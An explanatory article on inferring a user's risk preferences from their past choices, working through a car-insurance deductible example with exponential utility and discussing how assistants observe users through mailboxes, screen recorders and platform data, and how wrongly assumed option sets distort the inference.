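# Inferring a user's risk preferences from observed choices

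## What a risk preference is and how a choice reveals it

A risk preference is how much expected gain a person will give up for more certainty, or how much certainty they will give up for a chance at a larger gain. Someone who takes a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing reveals a preference for certainty, because the flip pays $50 on average and they gave up $10 of that to be sure of getting $40. Economists have tried to measure such preferences since at least the 1940s, first with gambles in the laboratory and later with choices people make with their own money. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) surveys the later work, which uses data on property insurance, television game shows and bets on horse races.

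An AI assistant that books travel, buys insurance or invests for someone often has to choose between options that differ in risk as well as price. It needs some risk preference to do so, and one way to find the user's is to look at their past choices.

### Two diners who agree on everything

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Restaurant A is new and fashionable but takes no reservations. Restaurant B is mediocre but does take them. Nate and Kate would each enjoy dinner at A more than twice as much as dinner at B. They each think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at A, and they know they can get one at B. Nate decides to try for a table at A, while Kate books one at B.

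They agree on the values and the odds, so their different choices of restaurant come from different risk preferences.

Suppose a dinner at B is worth 10 to each of them, a dinner at A is worth 24, and going home hungry is worth 0. Economists call these numbers utilities, and they measure how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. (Expected value is the same average taken over dollars instead of utilities.) Trying for A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 0 = 12, and booking B has an expected utility of 10. A risk-neutral person looks only at the average, so they try for A. Kate is risk-averse, since she accepts a lower average to avoid the bad outcome. A risk-seeking person accepts a lower average for a chance at the best outcome.

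We can represent Kate's caution separately from her utilities or build it into them. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which keeps the two separate, a risk-averse person shrinks the probability of doing better than the worst case, for example by squaring it. Kate's 50% chance at A then counts as 25%, so the gamble is worth 0.25 × 24 = 6, and she prefers B. The other approach builds caution into the shape of the utility curve. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the graph of utility against money bends downward, and the person dislikes gambles because a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds.

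Clatterbuck and colleagues make a good argument for keeping risk attitudes separate from utilities. They introduce a third diner, Tate, who has no aversion to risk but dislikes the food at A. Tate also books B. If we treat Kate's caution as part of her utilities, she may look exactly like Tate. But an assistant ought to treat them differently, because Kate would be delighted if A started taking reservations and Tate would not care.

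They also point to a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Offer people a certain $1 million, or else an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. Now offer an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Most take the $5 million gamble. Writing u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three prizes, the first choice requires

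0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

and the second requires exactly the reverse. No utility curve, however it bends, can produce both.

Most economists who estimate risk preferences from insurance data still attribute the caution to the curvature of the utility function. This lets them describe a person's risk preference with a single number. They can then use a purchase to set limits on that number. The worked example below uses the same approach and has the same weaknesses.

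### Why an assistant needs to know, and two ways to find out

An assistant that knew only the diners' rankings and the odds would have to send Nate and Kate to the same restaurant. Defaulting to risk neutrality would suit few people. In a laboratory study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues review, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some models have stable risk preferences of their own, based on their choices in simulated drone navigation, medical triage and investment decisions. An assistant without information about the user's risk preferences may well act on those of its underlying model.

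Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) note in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that software agents that shop for people never observe a user's true preferences. The agents have to rely on indirect evidence from the prompt, earlier conversation, past behaviour and demographic details.

Two of these stand-ins are the stated preference, which the person reports in words or in answer to a question, and the revealed preference, which somebody infers from what the person chose. A stated preference can leave out something important. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may come back with a nonrefundable ticket and a very long layover, because the traveller never thought to rule these out. Inferring a preference from choices avoids the need to put it into words, but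 a few choices are not enough to determine it.

Ellis and Huang compared how well a person's past choices and written instructions predict their later choices. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then make 13 new choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier choices and 71% from the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced similar results.

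A lead of three percentage points is modest, and the results varied a lot between participants. Choices worked better for about half of them, while instructions worked better for a quarter. Participants who showed Allais-type patterns more often were harder to predict with either method, though accuracy fell less with choices. When participants had to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

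For a builder, though, it matters that the experiment was simpler than most real purchases. Participants saw both lotteries in each pair on the screen, with the odds printed next to them, and had nobody else to please.

### One insurance choice, worked through

Choosing a car insurance deductible is a good real-world example of a choice about risk. Collision cover pays for crash damage to the policyholder's own car, and the deductible is the part of the damage that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. A lower deductible comes with a higher premium, so the policyholder chooses between paying a little more for certain and keeping the chance of a larger bill.

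Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, studied 7,736 households that bought car and home policies from one American insurer between 2003 and 2007. The average collision premium was $145 for a $1,000 deductible, $187 for a $500 deductible and $243 for a $250 deductible. These averages are useful as an illustration, but perhaps no household faced exactly these three prices, because premiums varied widely. The premium for the $500 deductible ran from $53 at the 1st percentile to $565 at the 99th.

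Suppose that a user faces these prices and picks the $500 deductible, as about two thirds of the households did. What does that reveal?

We can compare the deductibles by their average cost, without any theory of utility. Lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $42 to the premium and saves $500 if there is a claim, so on average it pays for itself if the chance of a claim is above 42/500, or 8.4%. Lowering it again to $250 costs another $56 and saves another $250, so the chance must be above 56/250, or 22.4%. A risk-neutral person therefore picks the $500 deductible if the chance of a claim is between 8.4% and 22.4%.

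Now suppose the chance of a claim is 5%, which is below these households' median of 7.7% but well within the range the researchers calculated. This example follows the researchers in assuming that a household has at most one claim in the year and that the damage exceeds every deductible.

| Deductible | Premium | Total cost after a claim | Average cost at a 5% claim chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $145 | $1,145 | $195.00 |
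| $500 | $187 | $687 | $212.00 |
| $250 | $243 | $493 | $255.50 |

The user's choice costs $17 more on average than the cheapest one. A risk-neutral person would not have paid that, so the user is risk-averse. But the user declined to pay a further $43.50 on average for the $250 deductible, so the aversion has a limit.

To turn this into a number takes a particular curve. A common one is the exponential utility function,

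u(w) = −exp(−rw)

where w is the person's wealth in dollars and r is the risk aversion coefficient. The higher r is, the more sharply the curve bends and the more risk-averse the person. As r shrinks towards zero, choices become those of a risk-neutral person.

Take a user with starting wealth W, a policy with premium p, and a deductible d. Without a claim the user ends the year with W − p, and with a claim, W − p − d. At a 5% claim chance the expected utility is

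−exp(−rW) × exp(rp) × [0.95 + 0.05 exp(rd)]

The first factor contains the user's wealth and is the same for every deductible, so it doesn't affect which deductible ranks highest. This is the main advantage of the exponential form, because an assistant, like an economist working from an insurer's files, often doesn't know how wealthy the person is.

The next step is to find the value of r at which the user would be indifferent between two deductibles. For $1,000 against $500, setting the two expected utilities equal and rearranging gives

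[exp(1000r) − exp(542r)] / [exp(42r) − 1] = 19

The right-hand side is the odds against a claim, 95 to 5, or 19. The left-hand side is the utility gained from the lower deductible after a crash, divided by the utility lost to its extra premium in a year without one. When r is close to zero, this ratio is about 458/42, or 10.9, which is too low to justify the lower deductible. It rises with r and reaches 19 at r ≈ 0.00073. A person prefers the $500 deductible if they are more risk-averse than that, and the $1,000 one if they are less.

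For $500 against $250 the same steps give

[exp(500r) − exp(306r)] / [exp(56r) − 1] = 19

and the solution is r ≈ 0.0045. Below that value the user prefers the $500 deductible, and above it the $250 one. Together the two comparisons put the user's r between about 0.00073 and 0.0045 per dollar.

The method works because each pair of deductibles has only one crossing point, the value of r above which the user prefers the safer policy to the riskier one. The menu, meaning all the options available when the user chose, also contained a $200 deductible at an average of $285 and a $100 deductible at $321. Neither narrows the range, because at these prices even a user with r at 0.0045 would prefer the $500 deductible to either of them.

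The same result can be expressed in dollars. For any r, the certain payment that a user would find exactly as bad as holding a given policy is p + (1/r) ln[0.95 + 0.05 exp(rd)]. The user picks the policy for which this payment is lowest.

| r | $1,000 deductible | $500 deductible | $250 deductible | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | $195 | $212 | $256 | $1,000 |
| 0.0005 | $209 | $215 | $256 | $1,000 |
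| 0.002 | $284 | $228 | $259 | $500 |
| 0.006 | $653 | $299 | $270 | $250 |

### A range, and how wide it is

One choice gives only a range of values for r, and the top of this range is about six times the bottom.

Barseghyan and colleagues calculate that, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000 (an average loss of $100), a person with r = 0.0025 would pay $300 and a person with r = 0.0037 would pay $431. Both values of r lie inside the user's range. By the same calculation, a person at the lower end of that range would pay about $140, and a person at the upper end about $506. The purchase is therefore consistent with a willingness to pay anywhere from about 1.4 to 5 times the average loss. If an assistant stored the midpoint of the range as the user's risk preference, that value would be mostly a guess.

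The range still rules out both risk neutrality and a willingness to pay almost anything to avoid a bill. Another choice at different prices could narrow it.

Even a narrow range would be limited by the assumption of an exponential utility curve, which implies that a person is as averse to a given gamble after becoming rich as before. But Barseghyan and colleagues point out in their survey of field estimates that economists typically believe people grow less averse to risk as they grow wealthier.

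The size of the stakes creates a more serious problem. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that under expected utility, a person who at any level of wealth would turn down a coin flip to lose $10 or win $10.10 must also turn down a coin flip to lose $1,000 or win any sum at all. The insurance example has the same problem. With exponential utility, a person refuses every coip flip whose possible loss is ln(2)/r or more, whatever the prize. That loss is about $155 at the top of the user's range of r and about $945 at the bottom, so even a user with the lowest r that fits the purchase would refuse to stake $945 on a coin flip for a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, so this r is best read as describing decisions about as large as a car insurance deductible, and an assistant should not apply it to a retirement account.

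A single number can also miss parts of a risk preference. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, also measured prudence and temperance in 658 adolescents. Prudence is roughly a preference for facing any unavoidable extra risk when one is better off, and temperance is roughly a preference for keeping separate risks apart. Both were strongly related to the adolescents' behaviour around health, addiction and money, and leaving them out could give a misleading picture of how risk preferences relate to behaviour. The exponential function can't represent them as separate traits, because r determines them all.

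### What the calculation takes for granted

The purchase itself supplies very little: a $500 deductible at $187. The rest of the calculation depends on three assumptions about the user.

One assumption is that the user considered and turned down every unchosen alternative, meaning every deductible on the menu that the user did not take. But the options the user considered, which economists call the consideration set, may be only part of the menu. The lower end of the range comes entirely from the comparison with the $1,000 deductible, so if the user never saw that option, the choice provides no evidence for the lower end.

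The calculation also assumes that the user believed the 5% chance of a claim. Expected utility depends on the probabilities a person believes, which can differ greatly from an insurer's estimates. Barseghyan and colleagues took their claim probabilities from a statistical model of past claims, which is reasonable for an insurer's customers as a group but is weak evidence of what any one driver expects. A user who thought the chance was 10% would pick the $500 deductible without being risk-averse.

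Finally, the user has to have chosen freely and for themselves. A partner who drives the same car may want more cover, or an employer may pick the policy. If the car loan required a deductible of $500 or less, the extra $42 reflects the lender's caution, not necessarily the user's.

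## Deciding what to record about the user

The insurance calculation started from a complete price list, but an assistant often has less information. If its only source is the user's mailbox, it may find one email confirming a policy with a $500 deductible for $187, and nothing about the other deductibles or their prices.

That email alone doesn't limit the risk aversion coefficient r. If the chance of a claim were still 5% but the insurer had quoted this user $165 for the $1,000 deductible instead of $145, the $1,000 policy would have cost $215 on average and the $500 policy $212, so a risk-neutral person would have bought the $500 policy. If instead the $250 deductible had cost $275 rather than $243, a user with r = 0.006, well above the range worked out earlier, would also have bought the $500 policy. The confirmation email would have been the same in both cases. Average prices are a poor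 substitute for the missing quotes because premiums varied widely between households.

Before choosing a utility curve, a builder therefore has to choose how the system will record the user's behaviour. This observation mechanism could be a trading log, a mailbox connection or a screen recorder.

### Watching instead of asking

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, a good set of observations would include choices made in varied circumstances, the options the user rejected, and choices that turned out badly as well as ones that turned out well.

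Users can't reliably supply all this from memory. A travel assistant could ask how early someone got to the airport for each of their last ten flights, but people forget such details, including which alternatives they turned down. They also remember surprising or unpleasant events better than ordinary ones, and some give answers that make them look good. Broad questions work better. In a survey of 22,000 Germans that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general tendency. But that estimate doesn't include the prices and alternatives that the insurance calculation needs.

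An assistant can record some of the user's choices by watching what they do. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investing assistant with access to a log of the user's activity in a trading app. The log doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and the assistant can look up what other stocks cost on the day of each trade. The recorded actions are also the kind the assistant will take for the user, so it is less likely to measure caution in one area of life and apply it in another.

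A mechanism for recording a user's choices can be too narrow or too expansive. If it is too narrow, it misses the circumstances of a choice, the reasons for it and the alternatives the user considered. For example, if a user sells half their shares in March, the log would look the same whether they were nervous about the market or needed a deposit for a house. If the mechanism is too expansive, the system finds meaning where there is none. It may assume the user checked more alternatives than they did, and then infer preferences the user never expressed.

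This warning is useful, but it can obscure that a builder needs to choose which data to record as well as how much. The trading app can record too little and too much at once. If it lists 3,000 stocks and the user compared three before buying one, the purchase is evidence about two comparisons, but a system that treats every listed stock as rejected would count 2,999. Logging which stocks the user looked at would fix this error, but adding the user's emails and photos would not.

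It helps to separate data about a choice from data about the rest of the user's life. Builders can often get a lot of data about the user's life while missing most of what they need to know about the choice.

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people typically ask a higher price to sell something, including a bet, than they would pay to buy it. Even with a complete trading log, a system could mistake this gap for a change in risk preference if it pools purchases and sales without marking which is which.

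### What one company's data leave out

A company usually records only what a person does on its own services. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Amazon, which may know what someone buys but not where they go or what they search for elsewhere. Companies have commercial reasons not to share such data, and many users don't want them to. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act also stops the largest platforms from combining personal data across their own core services without the user's consent.

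These gaps matter a great deal for risk preferences because the risk of a choice depends on what else the person has. A trading log full of volatile shares suggests a risk-seeking investor, but the same person may keep 95% of their savings in a deposit account at another bank. Someone who buys a nonrefundable flight may have a credit card that covers cancellations, which the airline's records don't show.

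Wang and colleagues propose that users combine their own data by downloading it from each company and giving it to an AI agent. They tried this with 15 people. In one test, an agent had to rank the products a participant bought over the next three months above 40 similar products. With a year of Amazon data, at least one real purchase appeared in the top five in 86.6% of 351 trials. Adding searches, shopping activity and viewing history from Google raised that to 90.0%.

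A second test showed a larger gain. The agent recommended YouTube videos outside each participant's usual viewing, and the share that participants wanted to watch rose from 45.3% to 58.3% when the agent also had their Google searches, Amazon history and posts on X.

Broader data therefore helped the agent find interests that did not appear in one service's data. But neither test measured whether the agent could identify why someone had bought or watched something, and Wang and colleagues doubt that even unlimited access to platform data would reveal the reason. A search for a laptop looks the same whether the laptop is for work or a gift. They also note that no platform directly records events such as a move or a new baby, though these can change a person's preferences in many areas at once.

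### What Google found when it connected the sources

Builders still have a good reason to collect a wide range of data about users. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that users' stated preferences are informative but scarce, so systems often rely on preferences inferred from behaviour.

Google has put this into a consumer product, Personal Intelligence, which it released as a beta in its Gemini app in January 2026. Users can connect services such as Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains how it works. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel, the model searches their email for the hotel booking and past restaurant reservations, and it may also use their photos, earlier chats and viewing history. Most people have far more email and photos than the model can process at once,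 so the system selects what seems relevant.

The same paper has an unusually frank list of the product's known failures. It doesn't give their frequency, but the examples show the kinds of error a builder should expect.

Several of these failures come from missing facts about a purchase. The model may find a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and suggest similar concerts, when the user bought the tickets as a birthday present for their brother. A shared household account can cause the same confusion. The model also tends to treat a purchase as final, so it may recommend the next book in a series when the user returned the first one a day after buying it. Even with access to years of email, the system's record is too narrow in these cases, because it lacks the fact that would change what the receipt means or fails to connect that fact to the receipt.

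A model can also have the right facts about a user but apply them where they don't belong, which Google calls "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. An assistant could make the same mistake with risk if it read that a user had bought full insurance on a rental car abroad and then steered their pension into cautious funds. A more detailed record of the rental wouldn't prevent this, because the error is in applying it to a different kind of decision.

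Information about a user can also go out of date. The model may not know about a divorce or a death, and may suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It can also miss corrections, and may recommend a steakhouse a week after a user has said they don't usually eat steak.

Collecting a wide range of data has a downside for the user even when the inferences are right. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, reports that Google updated its policy in October to clarify that it could use information shared through Personal Intelligence to personalise advertising. By default, Google doesn't use the content of Gmail, Drive and Photos for targeted ads, but it could if the user connects them to eligible services. Users can disconnect them later, though data Google has already saved may remain in their search history.

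### Recording the whole screen

A screen recorder isn't limited to one company's data, because it captures whatever the user does on the computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that works this way. It takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks, and an AI model turns the screenshots into a written account of what the user did. A filter then tries to remove anything the user wouldn't expect the system to keep, such as banking details.

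Next, a language model writes short statements about the user and gives each one a confidence score. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, the model might conclude that the user has been invited to a friend's wedding (confidence 1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4). As new observations arrive, the system retrieves related statements and revises them. Together the statements form a profile, the system's stored estimate of what the user is like and wants.

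Shaikh and colleagues first tested the method on email. Eighteen people each gave the system their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements. They rated about 76% as accurate. In a second test, five people let the system record their screens for five days, and accuracy was about 79%.

Those figures are respectable, but a system that chooses its own statements can easily be accurate. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that it could score well by reporting that the user is using a computer. Versions of the system that couldn't look up earlier statements were almost as accurate in the email test, at 73% to 74%. One participant marked as correct a statement that they were aware of the risks of investing, including the possible loss of money. Almost any investor could agree with that, so it doesn't help an assistant choose a fund.

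The confidence scores are more useful if an assistant can tell from them which statements to trust. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and giving every statement 50% confidence would score 0.25. Their system scored 0.17 on email, much better than the 0.36 of the version that revised its statements without looking up related ones. But giving every statement 76% confidence would have scored about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24). On screen recordings the system scored 0.28, worse than giving every statement 50% confidence.

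Most of this error came from the system being underconfident, which is safer than overconfidence for an assistant that may act on the result. In the email test, participants also rated every statement with the highest confidence as accurate. But the system made some confident mistakes, such as inferring an interest from a phishing email and giving it a fairly high score. In a financial assistant, a few unsolicited emails promoting cryptocurrency could make a cautious user look like a speculator. The system also sometimes put too much weight on a recent purchase or a single hobby.

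A screen recorder also misses some activity, such as the things participants mentioned doing on their phones. One participant said they would never have installed the software if they hadn't known and trusted the researcher.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to infer why users do what they do. It also starts with screenshots, groups a day's observations and lists possible motives behind them, then repeats this across days to find motives that recur. The earlier system reported that one participant used a particular timer website, while the new one inferred that he often used productivity tools in reaction to work that had already piled up.

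Nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days, then rated statements from both systems on a scale from −3 to 3. They found the new statements much more revealing (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues say that the extra depth didn't sacrifice accuracy, because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). With only nine participants, that is weak evidence that the two systems are equally accurate, and the researchers expected a system that interprets more to be less accurate.

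In a separate trial with 12 other people, the system recorded one woman only during her spring break, and she said that several of its conclusions fitted who she was that week but not how she saw herself. The system treated another participant's time cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but he didn't think he should cook less. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to overinterpret behaviour, and that an outside observer will always lack some context.

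### Why more data does not supply the reason

Suppose a traveller always books direct flights. They may be avoiding the risk of a missed connection, or they may just want to arrive sooner. If both explanations predict a direct flight equally well, a booking gives no reason to favour either one. In terms of probability,

odds after the booking = odds before × (chance of the booking if cautious / chance of the booking if in a hurry)

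When the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. The assistant therefore learns nothing about the traveller's caution, even from fifty such bookings.

One booking made under different circumstances could be more informative. Suppose no direct flight is available, and the traveller must choose between a fast route with a 35-minute connection and a slower one with a three-hour connection. Someone in a hurry would tend to take the fast route, and someone worried about missing a flight would tend to take the slow one. This is why Clatterbuck and colleagues ask for choices from varied circumstances, not just many similar ones.

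Google's launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives an everyday example of the same problem. Hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course may lead the model to infer that they love golf, when they are there because their son does. Another hundred photos wouldn't help distinguish a keen golfer from a devoted parent, since either could have that many. A system that treated each photo as new evidence of a love of golf would become more confident without becoming more accurate.

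A coincidental pattern usually fades as more observations come in. But as Clatterbuck and colleagues stress, drawing on work by David Lazer and others, a builder with a lot of data must still ask whether it measures the right thing.

*PersonaTrail* (2026) tests how well AI agents infer a user's preferences from their browsing history. One user repeatedly clicks on both "Mystery" and a filter for ratings above 6.0 on the same film website. Counting the clicks reveals both habits but not which one matters for a new request. Picking the most frequent choice worked well, with an accuracy of about 78% to 86%, only when the researchers also supplied the type of preference the request was about.

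An assistant can sometimes predict a user's choice without knowing the reason for it. If a user has renewed a car insurance policy with a $500 deductible for five years because their car loan requires a deductible of $500 or less, the assistant can easily predict a sixth renewal from the first five. But that prediction may fail once the user pays off the loan. The earlier renewals don't show whether the user is cautious and would probably keep the $500 deductible, or was only obeying the lender and might switch to $1,000.

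### A record for one risky choice

The most useful thing to store is a short record of each risky choice, written at the time of the choice. Here is one for the insurance purchase. Any entries that can't be worked out from the prices are invented but plausible.

| Field | Entry | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | Deductibles of $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000 | Treating a policy that the insurer never offered as one the user rejected |
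| Options opened | $250, $500 and $1,000 | Treating every policy on the page as one the user examined |
| Prices displayed | $321, $285, $243, $187 and $145, in the same order as the options shown | Filling in average prices that this user never faced |
| Odds displayed | None | Assuming that the page told the user about the 5% chance of a claim |
| Default | None | Treating acceptance of a preselected policy as an active choice |
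| Who it was for | The user's own car | Storing a choice made for someone else as the user's own preference |
| Reversed | No, as of 30 days later | Counting a purchase that the user soon undid |

The prices make the confirmation email usable as evidence again, because they restore both limits on r (about 0.00073 and 0.0045). The limits still depend on the 5% chance of a claim, a figure the user never saw.

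Recording a reversal can matter as much as recording prices. Suppose the user switched to the $1,000 deductible a week later at the same prices. On the same assumptions as before, that final choice implies that r is below 0.00073, a range that includes risk neutrality. If a system had stored only the original purchase, every value in the range it inferred would be too high.

The list of options the user opened is less conclusive, because a user may open a page and ignore it, or compare five prices in a table without opening anything. Estimating which options the user weighed is a separate problem, but without this list there is much less data for the estimate.

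The record should list the default as "none" only if the page had no default. If the assistant couldn't tell whether there was one, the field should stay blank, because entering "none" would treat the user's choice as active without evidence.

The fields an assistant can fill depend on how it observes the user. A mailbox connection usually provides the chosen option and its price, and sometimes a cancellation. A screen recorder can capture the whole menu of options and the pages the user opened, and it could extract these fields and then delete the screenshots. An assistant that presents the options itself is in the best position because it already has the options, prices, odds and default, and it can log which options the user opens without monitoring anything else. It may still have to ask who the purchase is for.

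The assistant should also record what the user turns down. Someone who declines travel insurance on nine trips and buys it on the tenth will have one receipt in their mailbox and probably no record there of the nine refusals. An assistant that learns only from receipts would wrongly infer that this person usually buys travel insurance.

Even a complete record can leave out the reason for a choice. For example, the table would not show that a lender had limited the user's choice. The assistant would have to learn that from the loan agreement or the user.

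## Establishing which options the user weighed

The calculation of r assumed that the user had weighed all five deductibles, but the record shows only that they opened three. If they never noticed one of the five, the fact that they didn't buy it is no evidence of how much risk they accept.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best option there. If they would have preferred an option on the second page, an observer who assumes they read both pages will wrongly infer that they prefer the one they picked.

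### The deductible example with one option unseen

Suppose the user never saw the $1,000 deductible, perhaps because it was behind a "more options" link, and chose the $500 deductible over the $250, $200 and $100 ones. At a 5% chance of a claim, the $500 policy is the cheapest of these on average, so a risk-neutral person would also have bought it.

A risk-seeking person would also prefer the $500 deductible, however much they like risk. For them r is negative, and the certain payment they would find as bad as holding a policy is less than the policy's average cost. That payment is therefore below $212 for the $500 deductible. For the $250 deductible it is at least $243, because the premium alone is that much.

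The range for r depends on which options the user weighed:

| Options weighed | Values of r that fit the purchase |
|---|---|
| All five | About 0.00073 to 0.0045 |
| All except $1,000 | Anything below 0.0045, including zero and negative values |
| All except $250 | About 0.00073 to 0.0062 |
| Only $500 and $1,000 | Anything above 0.00073 |
| Only $500 | Any value |

If the user overlooked the $250 deductible, it makes little difference, because their rejection of the $200 one sets almost the same upper limit on their risk aversion. But if they overlooked the $1,000 deductible, there is no lower limit, because the menu has no other option riskier than the one they bought.

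People probably overlook options like this quite often. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) estimates that at least 67% to 75% of households, depending on the group, chose deductibles that its model can explain only if they didn't consider every available option.

### Where the assumed options enter the calculation

So far the example has assumed that the user always picks the best option they weighed. Since people make mistakes, systems that learn from choices often use a softer rule:

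P(choice) = exp(β × value of the chosen option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the assumed options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake.

To apply the rule to the deductibles, we define each policy's value as the negative of the certain payment that the user would find just as bad. For illustration, we set β at 0.05 per dollar, which makes the user about 2.7 times as likely to pick a policy as to pick one that is $20 worse. We then compare a risk-neutral user with a cautious one whose r is 0.002.

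| | System assumes all five options | System leaves out $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the risk-neutral user picks $500 | 29% | 88% |
| Chance that the cautious user picks $500 | 76% | 80% |
| Odds that the purchase gives in favour of caution | 2.6 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

The numerator is the same in both columns. Only the sum in the denominator changes, but that is enough to reverse the conclusion. Starting from even odds, a system would assign a 73% probability to the user being cautious if it assumed the user weighed all five options, and 47% if it left out the $1,000 deductible.

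Repeated purchases make the mistake worse. If the user renews the policy every year without ever seeing the $1,000 deductible, and the system counts each renewal as another rejection of it, five purchases raise the odds in favour of caution to more than 120 to 1. If the system considers only the options the user saw, the same five purchases slightly favour risk neutrality.

### Five ways to get the options wrong

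*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of mistake with a simulated robot that learns what a person wants from what they do. In its introductory example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

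Choice set misspecification occurs when the options a robot assumes a person weighed differ from those the person did weigh. "Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" divides it into five classes, according to how the two sets differ and whether the person saw the option that was best by their own preferences.

| Class | Assumed options, compared with those weighed | Did the person see the best option? | Mean regret |
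|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Some extra | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The classes leave out cases where the person picks an option outside the set the robot assumed was available. In those cases the robot can detect that its assumption is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on a safe behaviour.

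The regret figures come from four gridworlds, which are maps of 20 × 20 squares. Each map has a start in one corner, a goal in the opposite corner and varying amounts of lava in between. A simulated human demonstrated the best route among those they were considering, and the robot inferred from it how much the human minded lava and long routes. The robot made this inference twice, once assuming the human's real options and once assuming the wrong ones, and planned a route from each conclusion. Regret is how much worse the robot's route was when it assumed the wrong options, so a negative number means that the mistake improved the route.

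Each class had 24 trials, and the median regret was zero in every class. The wrong options usually didn't change the robot's route enough to matter. The mean for class B3 is high because of a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

These averages are imprecise. The spread that Freedman and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.13 for class B2 and 1.3 for class B3, so neither mean is two standard errors above zero. The −0.04 for class A2 is well within the noise. There is still a good theoretical reason to expect class B3 to be the worst, because it is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot assumes. In one example, the person weighed two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives in the robot's set were shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long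 routes and lots of lava.

The same thing can happen with insurance. Imagine a risk-neutral user whose car dealer has quoted $340 for a policy with a $100 deductible. On the insurer's page they notice only the $250 deductible at $243, and they buy it because it is the better of the two offers they know. The assistant has no record of the dealer's quote and assumes that the user compared the $1,000, $500 and $250 deductibles. The $250 deductible is the worst of these for a risk-neutral person, so the assistant infers that r is above 0.0045 when it is zero.

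Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias in a fifth gridworld. The human considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. Since the human hadn't thought of that route, they demonstrated a long one that crossed lava, and the robot drew the wrong conclusion. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the mean for class B2. This was a single illustrative case, but the mistaken assumption behind it was small.

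### When it is safe to assume a large set

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a large set of options. This makes class B3 less likely, because a large set is more likely to include everything the user weighed, but it also raises the chance of including options the user never checked, the danger Clatterbuck and colleagues warn about.

The advice works if the person saw their best option. The user with r = 0.002 who never saw the $1,000 deductible would have turned it down anyway, so an assistant that wrongly assumes they saw it still correctly concludes that they prefer the $500 deductible. If the user is risk-neutral, the same assumption leads to a false conclusion.

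The same unseen option puts one user in class A2 and another in class B2. The assistant can't tell which class a user is in, because that depends on r, which it is trying to infer.

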